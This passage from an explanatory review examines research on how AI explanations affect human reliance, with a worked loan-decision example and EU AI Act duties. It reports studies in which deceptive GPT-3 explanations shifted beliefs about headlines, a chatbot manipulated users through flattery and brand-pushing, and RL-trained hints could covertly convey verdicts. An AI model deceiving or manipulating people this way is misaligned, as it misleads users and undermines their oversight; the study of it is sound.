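| Mildly persuasive explanation | Higher, but not significantly | 18 of 80 (22.5%) |
| Extremely persuasive explanation | No significant difference | 19 of 80 (23.8%) |

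Only the neutral text reliably raised reliance, and the increase tapered off with the extreme text, perhaps because people found it unconvincing. The instructions for the extreme version called for propaganda and logical fallacies, so people may have reacted to bad arguments as well as to the tone. A confident tone with plausible reasons could have a different effect.

Following the AI more often did not make people more accurate, even though the AI was usually right. To find out why, Marusich and colleagues looked separately at correct and incorrect predictions, an analysis they had not planned in advance. With explanations, people's reliance on wrong predictions rose as much as their reliance on correct ones, and sometimes more.

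As in the earlier example of loan officers, losses on wrong predictions can cancel out gains on correct ones. Suppose the AI is right 70% of the time. If people follow its correct predictions 3 percentage points more often and its wrong ones 7 points more often, their accuracy stays the same while their discernment falls by 4 points. If they instead followed both kinds 5 points more often, their accuracy would rise by 2 points, which a comparison between groups of 80 people could easily miss.

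Fewer people in the two persuasive groups outperformed the AI, but the difference, about six people in 80, was not statistically significant. People took longest to decide after reading the extreme text, even though the timer started only when the whole explanation had appeared.

### Longer and surer answers

If a neutral explanation can make people rely more on wrong predictions, they may be responding to features of the prose that have little to do with its argument. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested two such features, length and expressed certainty, in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. Their 301 participants read answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o and estimated the probability that each was right.

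In the first round, 122 people saw the models' usual explanations. In the second, another 179 saw explanations in nine styles, which combined three levels of certainty ("not sure", "somewhat sure" and "sure") with three lengths. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. The briefest style contained only a statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]", with no reasons.

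People were more confident in answers that sounded surer. They were also more confident in answers with long explanations than in those with short ones, and least confident in answers without reasons. But the extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The researchers measured this by the chance that a person would rate a randomly chosen right answer as more likely to be correct than a randomly chosen wrong one, which is 0.5 for someone who is guessing. The average was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 without reasons, a difference too small to be meaningful.

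These scores were low partly because the study spread the three levels of certainty evenly across the questions, so "I am sure" did not indicate whether an answer was right. With the models' usual explanations, people scored about 0.6. The models' probabilities for their own answers scored about 0.75 to 0.78, so the probabilities contained useful information about likely mistakes that the explanations did not convey.

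Steyvers and colleagues then looked only at cases in which the wording happened to match the model's confidence. There, people's estimates were more realistic and better separated right answers from wrong ones. Their own answers were no more accurate, however, because most people did not know enough to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. Across the multiple-choice experiments, when people rejected the model's answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. A loan officer who can check the applicant's file might make better use of a warning that the model is unsure.

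Training may be one reason models sound surer than they should. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that people who rate outputs for reinforcement learning prefer detailed explanations, so the models learn to write them. This resembles the selection Herman warned about, with people rewarding length and assurance.

*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026) describes an experiment by Li and colleagues in which people became more confident in their own judgements when the AI expressed more confidence. The effect lasted after people stopped working with the AI, and feedback only partly reduced it.

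Longer text is not always more persuasive, though. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), neither the length nor the readability of a chatbot's answers predicted how persuasive they were. The study varied the chatbot's warmth and how much it tailored answers to the user. Length changed only as a side effect, so unlike the study by Steyvers and colleagues, this one could not isolate the effect of length.

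### Turning a chart into a story

Prose can also make an explanation easier to understand. In *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models*, Martens, Hinns and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 turn SHAP's lists of contributions into short stories about why a model had made a prediction. They told it to cover only the most important factors and to finish with a summary. *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations* (2026) gives more detailed guidance for such stories, which should have a beginning, middle and end, make causes clear and avoid reading like a list.

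In a survey, 66 members of the public found the stories convincing in 93.2% of cases, while 36 data scientists found them convincing in 77.8%. Another 68 people then took the role of a bank employee and answered questions about a model's credit decisions, using a story for some and a SHAP chart for others.

| Task | With a story | With a chart |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the best one-sentence summary of the decision | 83.8% correct | 33.8% correct |
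| Work out how changes in two factors would affect the decision | 64.7% correct | 48.5% correct |
| Choose the statement that matches the explanation | 67.6% correct | 61.7% correct |
| Make their own credit decision | 44.1% agreed with the model | 44.1% agreed with the model |

The differences on the first two tasks were statistically significant. The first task favoured the stories because each one ended with a summary. The second is better evidence of understanding, because people had to apply the explanation to a new situation. However, every question was about a different applicant, so some cases may have been easier than others.

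The stories improved scores on these tasks without making people agree with the model more often. But Martens and colleagues did not measure whether people's own credit decisions were right, so we cannot tell from the study whether better understanding led to better decisions. They also compared the stories only with a technical chart, so a plain list such as "overdrawn account; no job" might have worked just as well.

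The stories could be convincing but inaccurate. In the paper's example of a refused loan, the story has the applicant living in "their own house", although according to the data they rent. Some data scientists objected that the stories made assumptions that went beyond the SHAP values.

A separate test with 82 people used pictures that an image classifier had misread. When GPT-4 was told which part of the picture had mattered, 75.4% of people found its explanation at least as convincing as their own. When it wasn't told, the figure was still 66.8%. In one picture, the classifier had mistaken a lighthouse for a missile. Without that information, GPT-4 attributed the mistake to the lighthouse's shape, but blurring a cloud changed the classifier's answer.

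### Explanations of true and false headlines

Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, tested how an AI's explanations changed people's beliefs. In the study, 589 Americans rated 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, they saw an AI's verdict and could revise their answer. Some saw only a label, "true" or "false", and others also saw an explanation written by GPT-3. About half of the feedback was wrong. The researchers called an explanation deceptive if it argued that a true headline was false or that a false one was true.

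The table gives the average belief in each kind of headline after the feedback, calculated from the study's statistical model.

| AI feedback | False headlines | True headlines | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct label | 1.68 | 3.62 | 1.94 |
| Correct label with honest explanation | 1.61 | 3.77 | 2.16 |
| Wrong label | 2.39 | 2.61 | 0.22 |
| Wrong label with deceptive explanation | 2.64 | 2.36 | −0.28 |

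Honest explanations helped people separate true headlines from false ones slightly better than correct labels alone. Deceptive explanations did more harm than wrong labels alone, and left people believing false headlines more than true ones. Most of that harm came from the wrong label, which by itself reduced the difference in belief between true and false headlines from 1.94 points to 0.22. The deceptive explanation lowered it by another 0.50.

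Danry and colleagues also found that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points on true headlines and 0.29 on false ones. They had not planned this comparison. False arguments may not be inherently more persuasive, since people who already lean towards the right answer have less room to move closer to it. Length and tone are unlikely to be the cause, because the two kinds of explanation did not differ significantly in word count, sentiment, reading level or subjectivity.

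People believed false headlines 0.35 points less when the deceptive explanation used faulty logic, meaning that even if the explanation were true, it would not have shown that the headline was true. For true headlines, faulty logic made no significant difference. People who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking were not clearly better protected, and those who considered themselves knowledgeable about a false headline were more susceptible to deceptive explanations of it.

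Explanations had no significant added effect when other participants judged trivia statements, but the materials are questionable. Flight recorders are orange, yet *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, lists "The black box in a plane is black" as a true statement and so counts an explanation that the boxes are bright orange as deceptive.

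### Whether readers can check the prose

These studies measured different effects of wording, and their participants had different means of checking what they read.

| Study | What varied | What readers could check it against | Main measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marusich and colleagues | Tone | The facts of each case | Accuracy and reliance |
| Steyvers and colleagues | Length and certainty | Mostly their own limited knowledge | Confidence in the AI's answer |
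| Martens and colleagues | Story or chart | The applicant's details, in the published examples | Convincingness and understanding |
| Danry and colleagues | Label with or without an explanation | Mainly what they already knew | Belief in headlines |

Belief and confidence shifted most clearly in the two studies where readers had the least to check the prose against. This is only suggestive, because those studies also differed from the others in measuring beliefs and estimates instead of decisions. Giving readers something to check may not be enough. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* notes that links to evidence have reduced overreliance in some studies, although few people open them.

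A newer experiment suggests how prose can help when readers have the argument in front of them. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 80 university students ten logic questions from the LSAT, which Bansal and colleagues had also used. ChatGPT-5 had answered six correctly and four incorrectly. The students could earn more by answering correctly themselves.

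| Shown with the AI's answer | Correct AI answers accepted | Wrong AI answers corrected | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Explanation by ChatGPT-5 | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Explanation by an expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Probabilities for each answer | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

The AI's explanations helped students accept its correct answers and correct its mistakes. Students who read them were more accurate than the AI, which scored 60%, but they left more than half of its errors uncorrected. Each group had only 20 students, and each student saw just four wrong answers.

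On visual puzzles, however, adding explanations written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet to the AI's answer did not make students more accurate. In a smaller study of such puzzles, with 27 students, explanations raised students' confidence but not their accuracy. Cohen and colleagues suggest that readers can follow a verbal argument about a verbal question more easily than one about shapes. The two tasks also used different models, so the improvement on the verbal questions could be due to better explanations from ChatGPT-5.

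These studies show that people can find an explanation convincing, or grow more confident in an answer, without becoming better at judging whether it is right. They do not establish that fluent prose always misleads, or that making it less persuasive would solve the problem. Neutral text produced the clearest rise in reliance in Marusich's experiment, and stories improved understanding in Martens's.

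It is uncertain how far these findings apply to current models. Cohen's LSAT experiment used ChatGPT-5, which is no longer among the newest models, and the other studies used GPT-3 to GPT-4o or models of similar age. Marusich and colleagues gave the same instructions to GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 and found broadly similar differences between the three styles, but they did not test the new text on people. A stronger model makes fewer mistakes but may argue more skilfully for those it does make, and these studies did not measure which effect matters more.

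## How to choose a form of explanation

People are more likely to check an explanation if checking it takes little effort. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) argues that users weigh this effort, consciously or not, against what they stand to gain. In many earlier studies, checking the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task without it, which would explain why people often just accepted the AI's answer.

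Verification cost is the effort a user needs to check an output with the help of its explanation. Suppose a loan officer makes the right decision 80% of the time by following the system and 95% of the time by checking it, and that a right decision is worth £10 to the officer. Checking is then worth 15% of £10, or £1.50. If the officer has to read the whole file, which takes £3 worth of time and effort, the officer does better to follow the system. If the explanation links to the one bank record that matters, checking might cost 25p and be worth doing. A lender could therefore reduce overreliance by making checks easier or by giving officers more reason to care about mistakes.

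### Five experiments with mazes

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this reasoning by asking 731 people to work out which of four exits a maze led to, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some saw only the AI's suggestion, while others also saw its route drawn on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the route went through a wall, so anyone who traced it would find the mistake. Easy mazes were 10 squares wide, medium ones 25 and hard ones 50.

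The estimates in the table come from statistical models and are not percentage points. A range that excludes zero indicates a clear difference.

| Experiment | New participants | What varied | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 340 | Route drawn or no route | Less overreliance with a route on hard mazes (1.74, range 0.89 to 2.76), but no clear difference on medium (0.92, −0.31 to 2.08) or easy ones (0.16, −1.68 to 2.17) |
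| 2 | 170 | Route drawn or written out | Less overreliance with a drawn route on medium mazes (1.63, 0.56 to 2.78) and hard ones (1.63, 0.69 to 2.57) |
| 3 | 31 | How clearly the drawing marked a mistake | No overreliance when the route turned blue after crossing a wall |
| 4 | 114 | Bonus of 1 cent or 50 cents for each correct answer | Less overreliance with the larger bonus (0.93, 0.41 to 1.46) |
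| 5 | 76 | Choice between higher pay and an explanation | People gave up more pay for explanations of harder mazes and for drawn routes |

The route saved people little effort on easy mazes because they could find the exit themselves. It saved them a lot on hard mazes, where people who had the route accepted fewer wrong suggestions.

The second experiment shows most directly that the form of an explanation matters. The written route ("left, up, right") contained the same information as the drawn one, but people had to match every word to a square. The written route did not reduce overreliance compared with giving no explanation.

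In the fifth experiment, participants chose between earning 100 credits with only the AI's suggestion and earning fewer credits with an explanation too. The option with an explanation started at 50 credits. This amount fell each time they chose the explanation and rose each time they declined it, which gave an estimate of what the explanation was worth to them. On medium mazes, they valued a drawn route 17 credits more than they did on easy mazes, and 19 credits more than a written route.

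These explanations were unusually helpful because the researchers made sure every wrong suggestion came with a visibly impossible route. The result for the blue route comes from only 15 people. The task was a low-stakes puzzle that some participants enjoyed, which may have made them more willing to check.

A route to the exit also proves that the answer is right, however the AI found it, but most explanations of AI systems don't provide such proof. A loan officer who reads "Missed payments: −25" can see what lowered the score and check the payments against a bank record, but no record shows whether the applicant would repay the loan. Vasconcelos and colleagues also cite a study in which doctors had no time for explanations of individual predictions and asked instead for evidence that someone had tested the tool in clinical use.

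### What a lender could show its officers

Lenders have several ways to make checking easier or more likely.

| Form | What the loan officer sees | How it could help | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable evidence | Each reason beside the record it came from | Makes a wrong fact quick to find | Cannot confirm a forecast |
| Stated probability | How likely the recommendation is to be right | Shows which cases need more care | Does not show what might be wrong |
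| Examples or contrasts | Similar applicants, or a change that would reverse the result | Shows where this case differs | The officer must work out which differences matter |
| Decision first, or delayed advice | The file, then the recommendation | Gives the officer time to form a view | Slower, and often unpopular |
| Partial explanation | Some of the reasoning | Leaves the officer to complete it | Gives the officer less to check |
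| Evidence for and against | The case for each option, with no recommendation | Makes the officer weigh both | More work, and no advice to follow |
| Layered detail | Two main reasons, with the rest a click away | Keeps the first view short | The officer may never click |

The maze results support using **checkable evidence**, as does a 2024 Microsoft review of about 50 papers. The review found that overreliance on generative AI fell when explanations focused on verification, when the AI expressed uncertainty in the first person, and when it criticised its own answers.

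*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a PhD thesis that Jingyi Sun submitted to the University of Copenhagen in July 2026, presents ways to link an explanation to evidence. Ordinary highlighting might mark "Rodney" and "California" as the words that most influenced a fact-checking model. Highlighting that shows interactions instead links "Rodney" in the claim to "Rodney" in the evidence, so a reader can see which passages the model compared. The thesis also presents two methods that use highlights to guide written explanations, to keep the prose close to the model's actual reasoning. One of them explains the source of a fact-checking model's uncertainty, which a probability alone cannot show.

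The thesis ends with the user study mentioned earlier, in which people who used the evidence more tended to trust the AI less. Sun argues that no single form or measure is enough for every task, because an explanation can be understandable, useful or faithful without being all three.

**A stated probability** is easy to show, and none of the explanations that Bansal and colleagues tested significantly improved accuracy over showing only the AI's answer and confidence score. The probability has to be realistic, so a lender would need to check it against actual repayments, especially when the economy changes.

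The best evidence for **examples** comes from Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, who tested them with photographs of meals, but loan applications are harder to compare at a glance.

Layered detail helped people take in more about a system's training data without feeling more burdened, but the study did not test whether they made better decisions about individual outputs.

### Making people think before they accept advice

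If people skip explanations because checking takes effort, a designer can also make skipping harder with cognitive forcing functions, which are features that make people think before they accept advice. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three of them on a task in which people chose which ingredient of a meal to replace to reduce its carbohydrates. One made people choose for themselves before seeing the AI's advice, another made them wait 30 seconds for it, and the third made them click to see it. The simulated AI was right about 75% of the meals, and the analysis covered 199 people.

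| | No AI | Explained advice, shown at once | Explained advice, with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient to replace, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing reduced overreliance by 16 percentage points but hardly changed overall accuracy. The averages imply that, when the AI was right, people with forcing chose the right ingredient about 67% of the time, compared with about 72% for people who saw the advice immediately. Forcing had made people more sceptical of good advice as well as bad. When the AI was wrong, people with forcing still did much worse than people who had no AI.

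There were no significant differences between the three versions of forcing. Some people who saw the advice immediately also saw the AI's confidence whenever it was unsure, but this made no significant difference either.

Forcing reduced overreliance from 77% to 57% among people who enjoy effortful thinking (a trait called "need for cognition"). Among the rest, the fall from 50% to 37% was not statistically significant, and when they rejected wrong advice, they often chose another wrong ingredient. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* likewise notes that people with a high need for cognition benefit more from forcing.

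Users may also resist designs that require more thought. In *To Trust or to Think*, people performed best on the cases the AI got wrong when they used the designs they liked and trusted least. *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in Communications of the ACM, describes an analysis of more than 100 studies, which found that people preferred to avoid mental effort across a wide range of tasks. A lender that judged the designs by a satisfaction survey would probably reject the most effective ones.

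Forcing does not always work. Vejandla and colleagues tested three forcing functions on 373 people who were judging the risk of violence in psychiatric cases with advice from a biased AI. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026) reports that none of the three reduced the effect of the AI's bias on decisions. The failure was clearest among people with a low need for cognition.

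Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested forcing with 150 people, who planned a trip and researched a work presentation with a chatbot that manipulated them, for example by flattering them or pushing particular brands. Without warnings, people followed 71.7% of the recommendations the chatbot steered them towards. Warnings at the moment of manipulation reduced this to 53.7%. When people also had to write a reply to each warning, they followed 63.0%, which was not significantly different from either of the other figures. Each group had only 30 people, so the results don't show that writing replies did harm, but they give no evidence that it helped.

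*Who Does What?* cites research in which cognitive forcing made automation bias worse, and mentions doctors who grew tired of alerts. A loan officer who has to confirm every recommendation may soon click through without thinking. In the hiring experiment by Chen, Gao and Liang, asking people to decide before seeing the AI's recommendation also failed to protect them.

Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies of appropriate reliance. Interventions improved appropriate reliance in seven, worsened it in five and had no clear effect in six. Lenders therefore cannot assume that a design that worked for decisions about meals will work for decisions about loans.

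### Leaving out some of the reasoning, or the recommendation

A partial explanation is a milder way to make people think. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (De Jong, Paananen and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 264 people looking for the shortest path through a network and 210 people correcting spelling and grammar. Everyone saw a suggested solution with a full explanation, a partial one or none. According to a summary by Poonsiriwong and colleagues, partial explanations reduced reliance on wrong answers compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more.

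The maze experiments suggest that when a full explanation lets people check an answer step by step, hiding some of the steps makes checking harder. A partial explanation makes more sense when a full one would persuade people without giving them anything to check.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues also cite a study in which an AI presented its assessment as a question. People judged the logic of statements better with the question than with an explanation of the assessment or no feedback. A system could ask an officer, "Do the missed payments show that this applicant would struggle to repay?" rather than state that missed payments make the applicant risky.

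In 2023, Miller proposed a bigger change, in which a system shows the evidence for and against each option without recommending one. He argues that explaining a recommendation leaves people with little to do except accept or reject it. For the refused applicant, the officer would see that income, job tenure, account age and savings added 44 points, and that debt, missed payments, recent enquiries and postcode took off 67. The officer would not see the final score or the word "refuse".

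*Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* supports part of this idea with an experiment on mental health emergencies. In it, 438 clinicians and 516 non-clinicians read summaries of calls to a fictional crisis hotline and chose whether to send medical help or the police. The researchers randomly varied whether the man in crisis was white or Black, and whether the summary described him as Muslim. Participants' decisions became biased when a biased AI recommended what to do, but stayed unbiased when the same bias affected only a flag describing the risk, which left them to decide how to respond.

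This change of wording took users no extra time, and it succeeded on a problem much like the one where Vejandla's three forcing functions failed. But the two studies used different cases and participants, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Miller's proposal gives up the benefit of good advice, which people already tend to ignore too often, according to the data that Berger and colleagues reanalysed. It also requires more thought, and *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* reports that people with a high need for cognition benefit more from explanations without recommendations. The adaptive explanations that Bansal and colleagues tried, which sometimes gave reasons for two answers, did not improve accuracy. But they still showed people which answer the AI recommended, so they did not fully test the proposal.

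### Training explanations on people's decisions

Developers can train a language model to write explanations that lead people to the right decision, instead of choosing a form by hand. In *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026) did this for readers judging whether a person or an AI had written a social media post. The explanations told readers what to look for, such as "Look for em dashes," without giving a verdict.

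Shu and colleagues first collected 21,263 decisions from 2,452 volunteers, who had hints written by ordinary language models. The volunteers were right only 51.3% of the time, barely better than guessing. The researchers then trained a program, the simulator, to predict how people would respond to a given post and hint. It predicted 71.0% of individual decisions correctly, close to the 72.9% maximum possible without knowing who was answering.

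Next, they used the simulator to train the language model Qwen 3.6 to write better hints. Each hint earned this reward:

reward = max(1 + ln q, −5)

Here q is the simulator's estimate of the chance that a reader of the hint would answer correctly, and ln is the natural logarithm. A hint with a q of 0.9 scores about 0.89, one with 0.5 scores 0.31 and one with 0.1 scores −1.30. The logarithm penalizes misleading hints especially heavily, and the −5 limits how much one extreme prediction can affect the training. A separate penalty discouraged long hints.

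In the final experiment, 693 new people made 7,455 decisions about posts that the model had not seen in training. People who read the new hints were right an estimated 63.7% of the time. The best of three other training methods used decisions generated by a language model instead of the volunteers' decisions, and people who read its hints were right 55.1% of the time. With hints from a model trained on an AI judge's preferences, the figure was 51.0%.

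This method partly avoids the selection for persuasion that Herman feared, because it rewards right answers rather than hints that are likeable or match what the reader already believes. Training on preferences gave poor results, which also suggests that a preferred hint is not necessarily useful, although these preferences came from an AI.

But a model can be rewarded for readers' right answers even if the readers understand nothing. Shu and colleagues acknowledge that a hint's wording can imply a verdict. For one AI-written post, "neatly balanced emotional contrasts" would suggest an AI, while "informal emotive language" would suggest a person, although both describe the same few words. A model could learn to pass on its guess about the author in this way. Readers' accuracy would then depend on whether the guess was right, and they would have no explicit verdict to question.

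The experiment does not show how much of the gain came from such cues. Researchers could find out by looking at posts where the hint implies the wrong author, or by taking the hints away and testing whether people had become better at the task. Every group saw hints, so the experiment also does not show how much they helped compared with reading the post alone. The language model was right 76.4% of the time when it did the task as a participant, so people who only wanted the answer might have done better to ask it.

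The method also depends on who sets the reward. Shu and colleagues cite earlier work that used similar models of human behaviour to make people agree with an AI, or to steer them towards a chosen decision. A lender could easily do this by accident. It never learns whether refused applicants would have repaid, and if it used its own system's decisions in place of those missing outcomes, it would be training explanations to make officers agree with the system.

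Herman's advice to describe first and adapt later would reduce the risk. The lender could fix the list of factors and their effects, train the language model only to choose the order and wording, and measure the loss of fidelity. Sun's use of highlights to guide written explanations has a similar aim, because it starts from what influenced the model rather than how readers respond.

### What EU law requires

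The European Union's AI Act specifies what some explanations must achieve but does not prescribe their form. It classifies systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those that detect fraud. Three of its articles are the most relevant to choosing a form of explanation.

Article 13 requires developers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for the organisations that use it "to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". Article 14 covers the human oversight described earlier and requires developers to design the system so that overseers can override it and stay aware of automation bias, which the article names. Article 86 gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. This right applies when the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect that the person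 considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

An amendment called the Digital Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the duties for high-risk systems, as The National Law Review reported that month.

| Duty | Who benefits | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| Output that users can interpret (Article 13) | The lender and its officers | 2 December 2027 |
| Effective human oversight, including awareness of automation bias (Article 14) | The officers, and indirectly applicants | 2 December 2027 |
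| Explanation of an individual decision (Article 86) | The refused applicant | Originally 2 August 2026 |

For high-risk systems built into regulated products, such as some medical devices, the first two duties start on 2 August 2028. The right in Article 86 is in a different chapter of the Act from the postponed duties, but it covers only decisions based on high-risk systems. It is therefore less certain how far applicants can rely on it before the other rules apply.

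Applicants refused by an automated decision can claim an explanation without waiting for the AI Act. The Court of Justice decided the Austrian phone contract case under the General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018. Article 86 of the AI Act applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right.

A lender could try to meet the duty on automation bias with a training course or an on-screen warning, but it should also check the decisions its officers make. In the *AI Watchdog* experiment, the warnings that made people follow fewer manipulative recommendations did not significantly increase how aware people said they were of the manipulation. A lender that only asked its officers whether they knew about automation bias would therefore not learn whether they resisted it.

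### A procedure for the loan officer and the applicant

This evidence supports choosing a form in five steps:

1. Name the decision that the reader has to make.
2. Find the error most likely to spoil that decision.
3. Pick a form that makes the error easy to see.
4. Check that the explanation is faithful.
5. Compare it with the output alone, on cases where the system is wrong.

The loan officer has to decide whether to accept the refusal or override it. The most useful errors to find are those that could have changed the result. The applicant scored 27 and needed 40. If the missed payments were a mistake, the score would be 52, and if the debt belonged to someone else, it would be 57. An understated income could also matter if the correct figure earned at least 13 more points. Mistakes about postcode and recent enquiries would not have changed the result, even together. The officer can therefore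 start with the missed payments, the debt and the income instead of checking the whole file.

A good explanation for this officer would show those facts beside the records they came from, along with what the applicant's score would be without each deduction. If the bank record shows no missed payments, the officer can see the mistake and its effect within seconds. The lender could also try hiding the recommendation until the officer has checked the facts, but it should test that separately because forcing has had mixed results.

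This form would leave out facts the system lacks, such as a new job, so the officer would still need the rest of the file.

To check faithfulness, the lender should correct each fact in the real system, not just in an explanation model, and see whether the score changes as explained. If a language model makes the decision, the lender should run each version several times.

For the last step, the lender could plant known mistakes in real applications, such as a payment wrongly recorded as missed. Half the officers would see the recommendation with the explanation, and half would see the same screen without it. The lender should measure how often officers reject recommendations based on planted mistakes, how often they follow sound ones, and how long they take.

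In such a test, the lender would need about 350 decisions on wrong recommendations in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in overreliance from 40% to 30%. If each officer saw 12 wrong recommendations, that would take about 30 officers per group, and probably more, because one person's decisions tend to be similar.

The applicant instead has to decide whether to contest the refusal and what to change before applying again. Applicants know their own finances, so they can easily spot a wrong fact if the letter is specific enough. "Missed payments in March and April" is much easier to check than "payment history". The letter should also mention the postcode deduction, which the applicant may want to challenge.

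A counterfactual helps the applicant with their next application more than a list of reasons does. The letter could say how far they would have to reduce their debts to qualify. The lender should check any such advice by running the changed application through the system, with side effects included. For example, an applicant who moves to a new job loses job-tenure points. The letter could also link to all eight factors.

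The lender should then test the letter on people who have not seen the system. Some would read about refusals based on a wrong fact and others about refusals based on correct facts, and each would decide whether to contest. For comparison, one group should receive only the refusal, and another should receive a short overview of the data used, because people with an overview judged decisions best in the study by Belton and colleagues. The letter works if people contest the mistaken refusals more often without contesting many more of the correct ones.

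If no explanation helps the officers, the lender can leave it off their screens and spend the money on a second reviewer for doubtful cases. The lender must still give applicants an explanation where the law requires one, and should use the version that best helped people tell mistaken refusals from sound ones.
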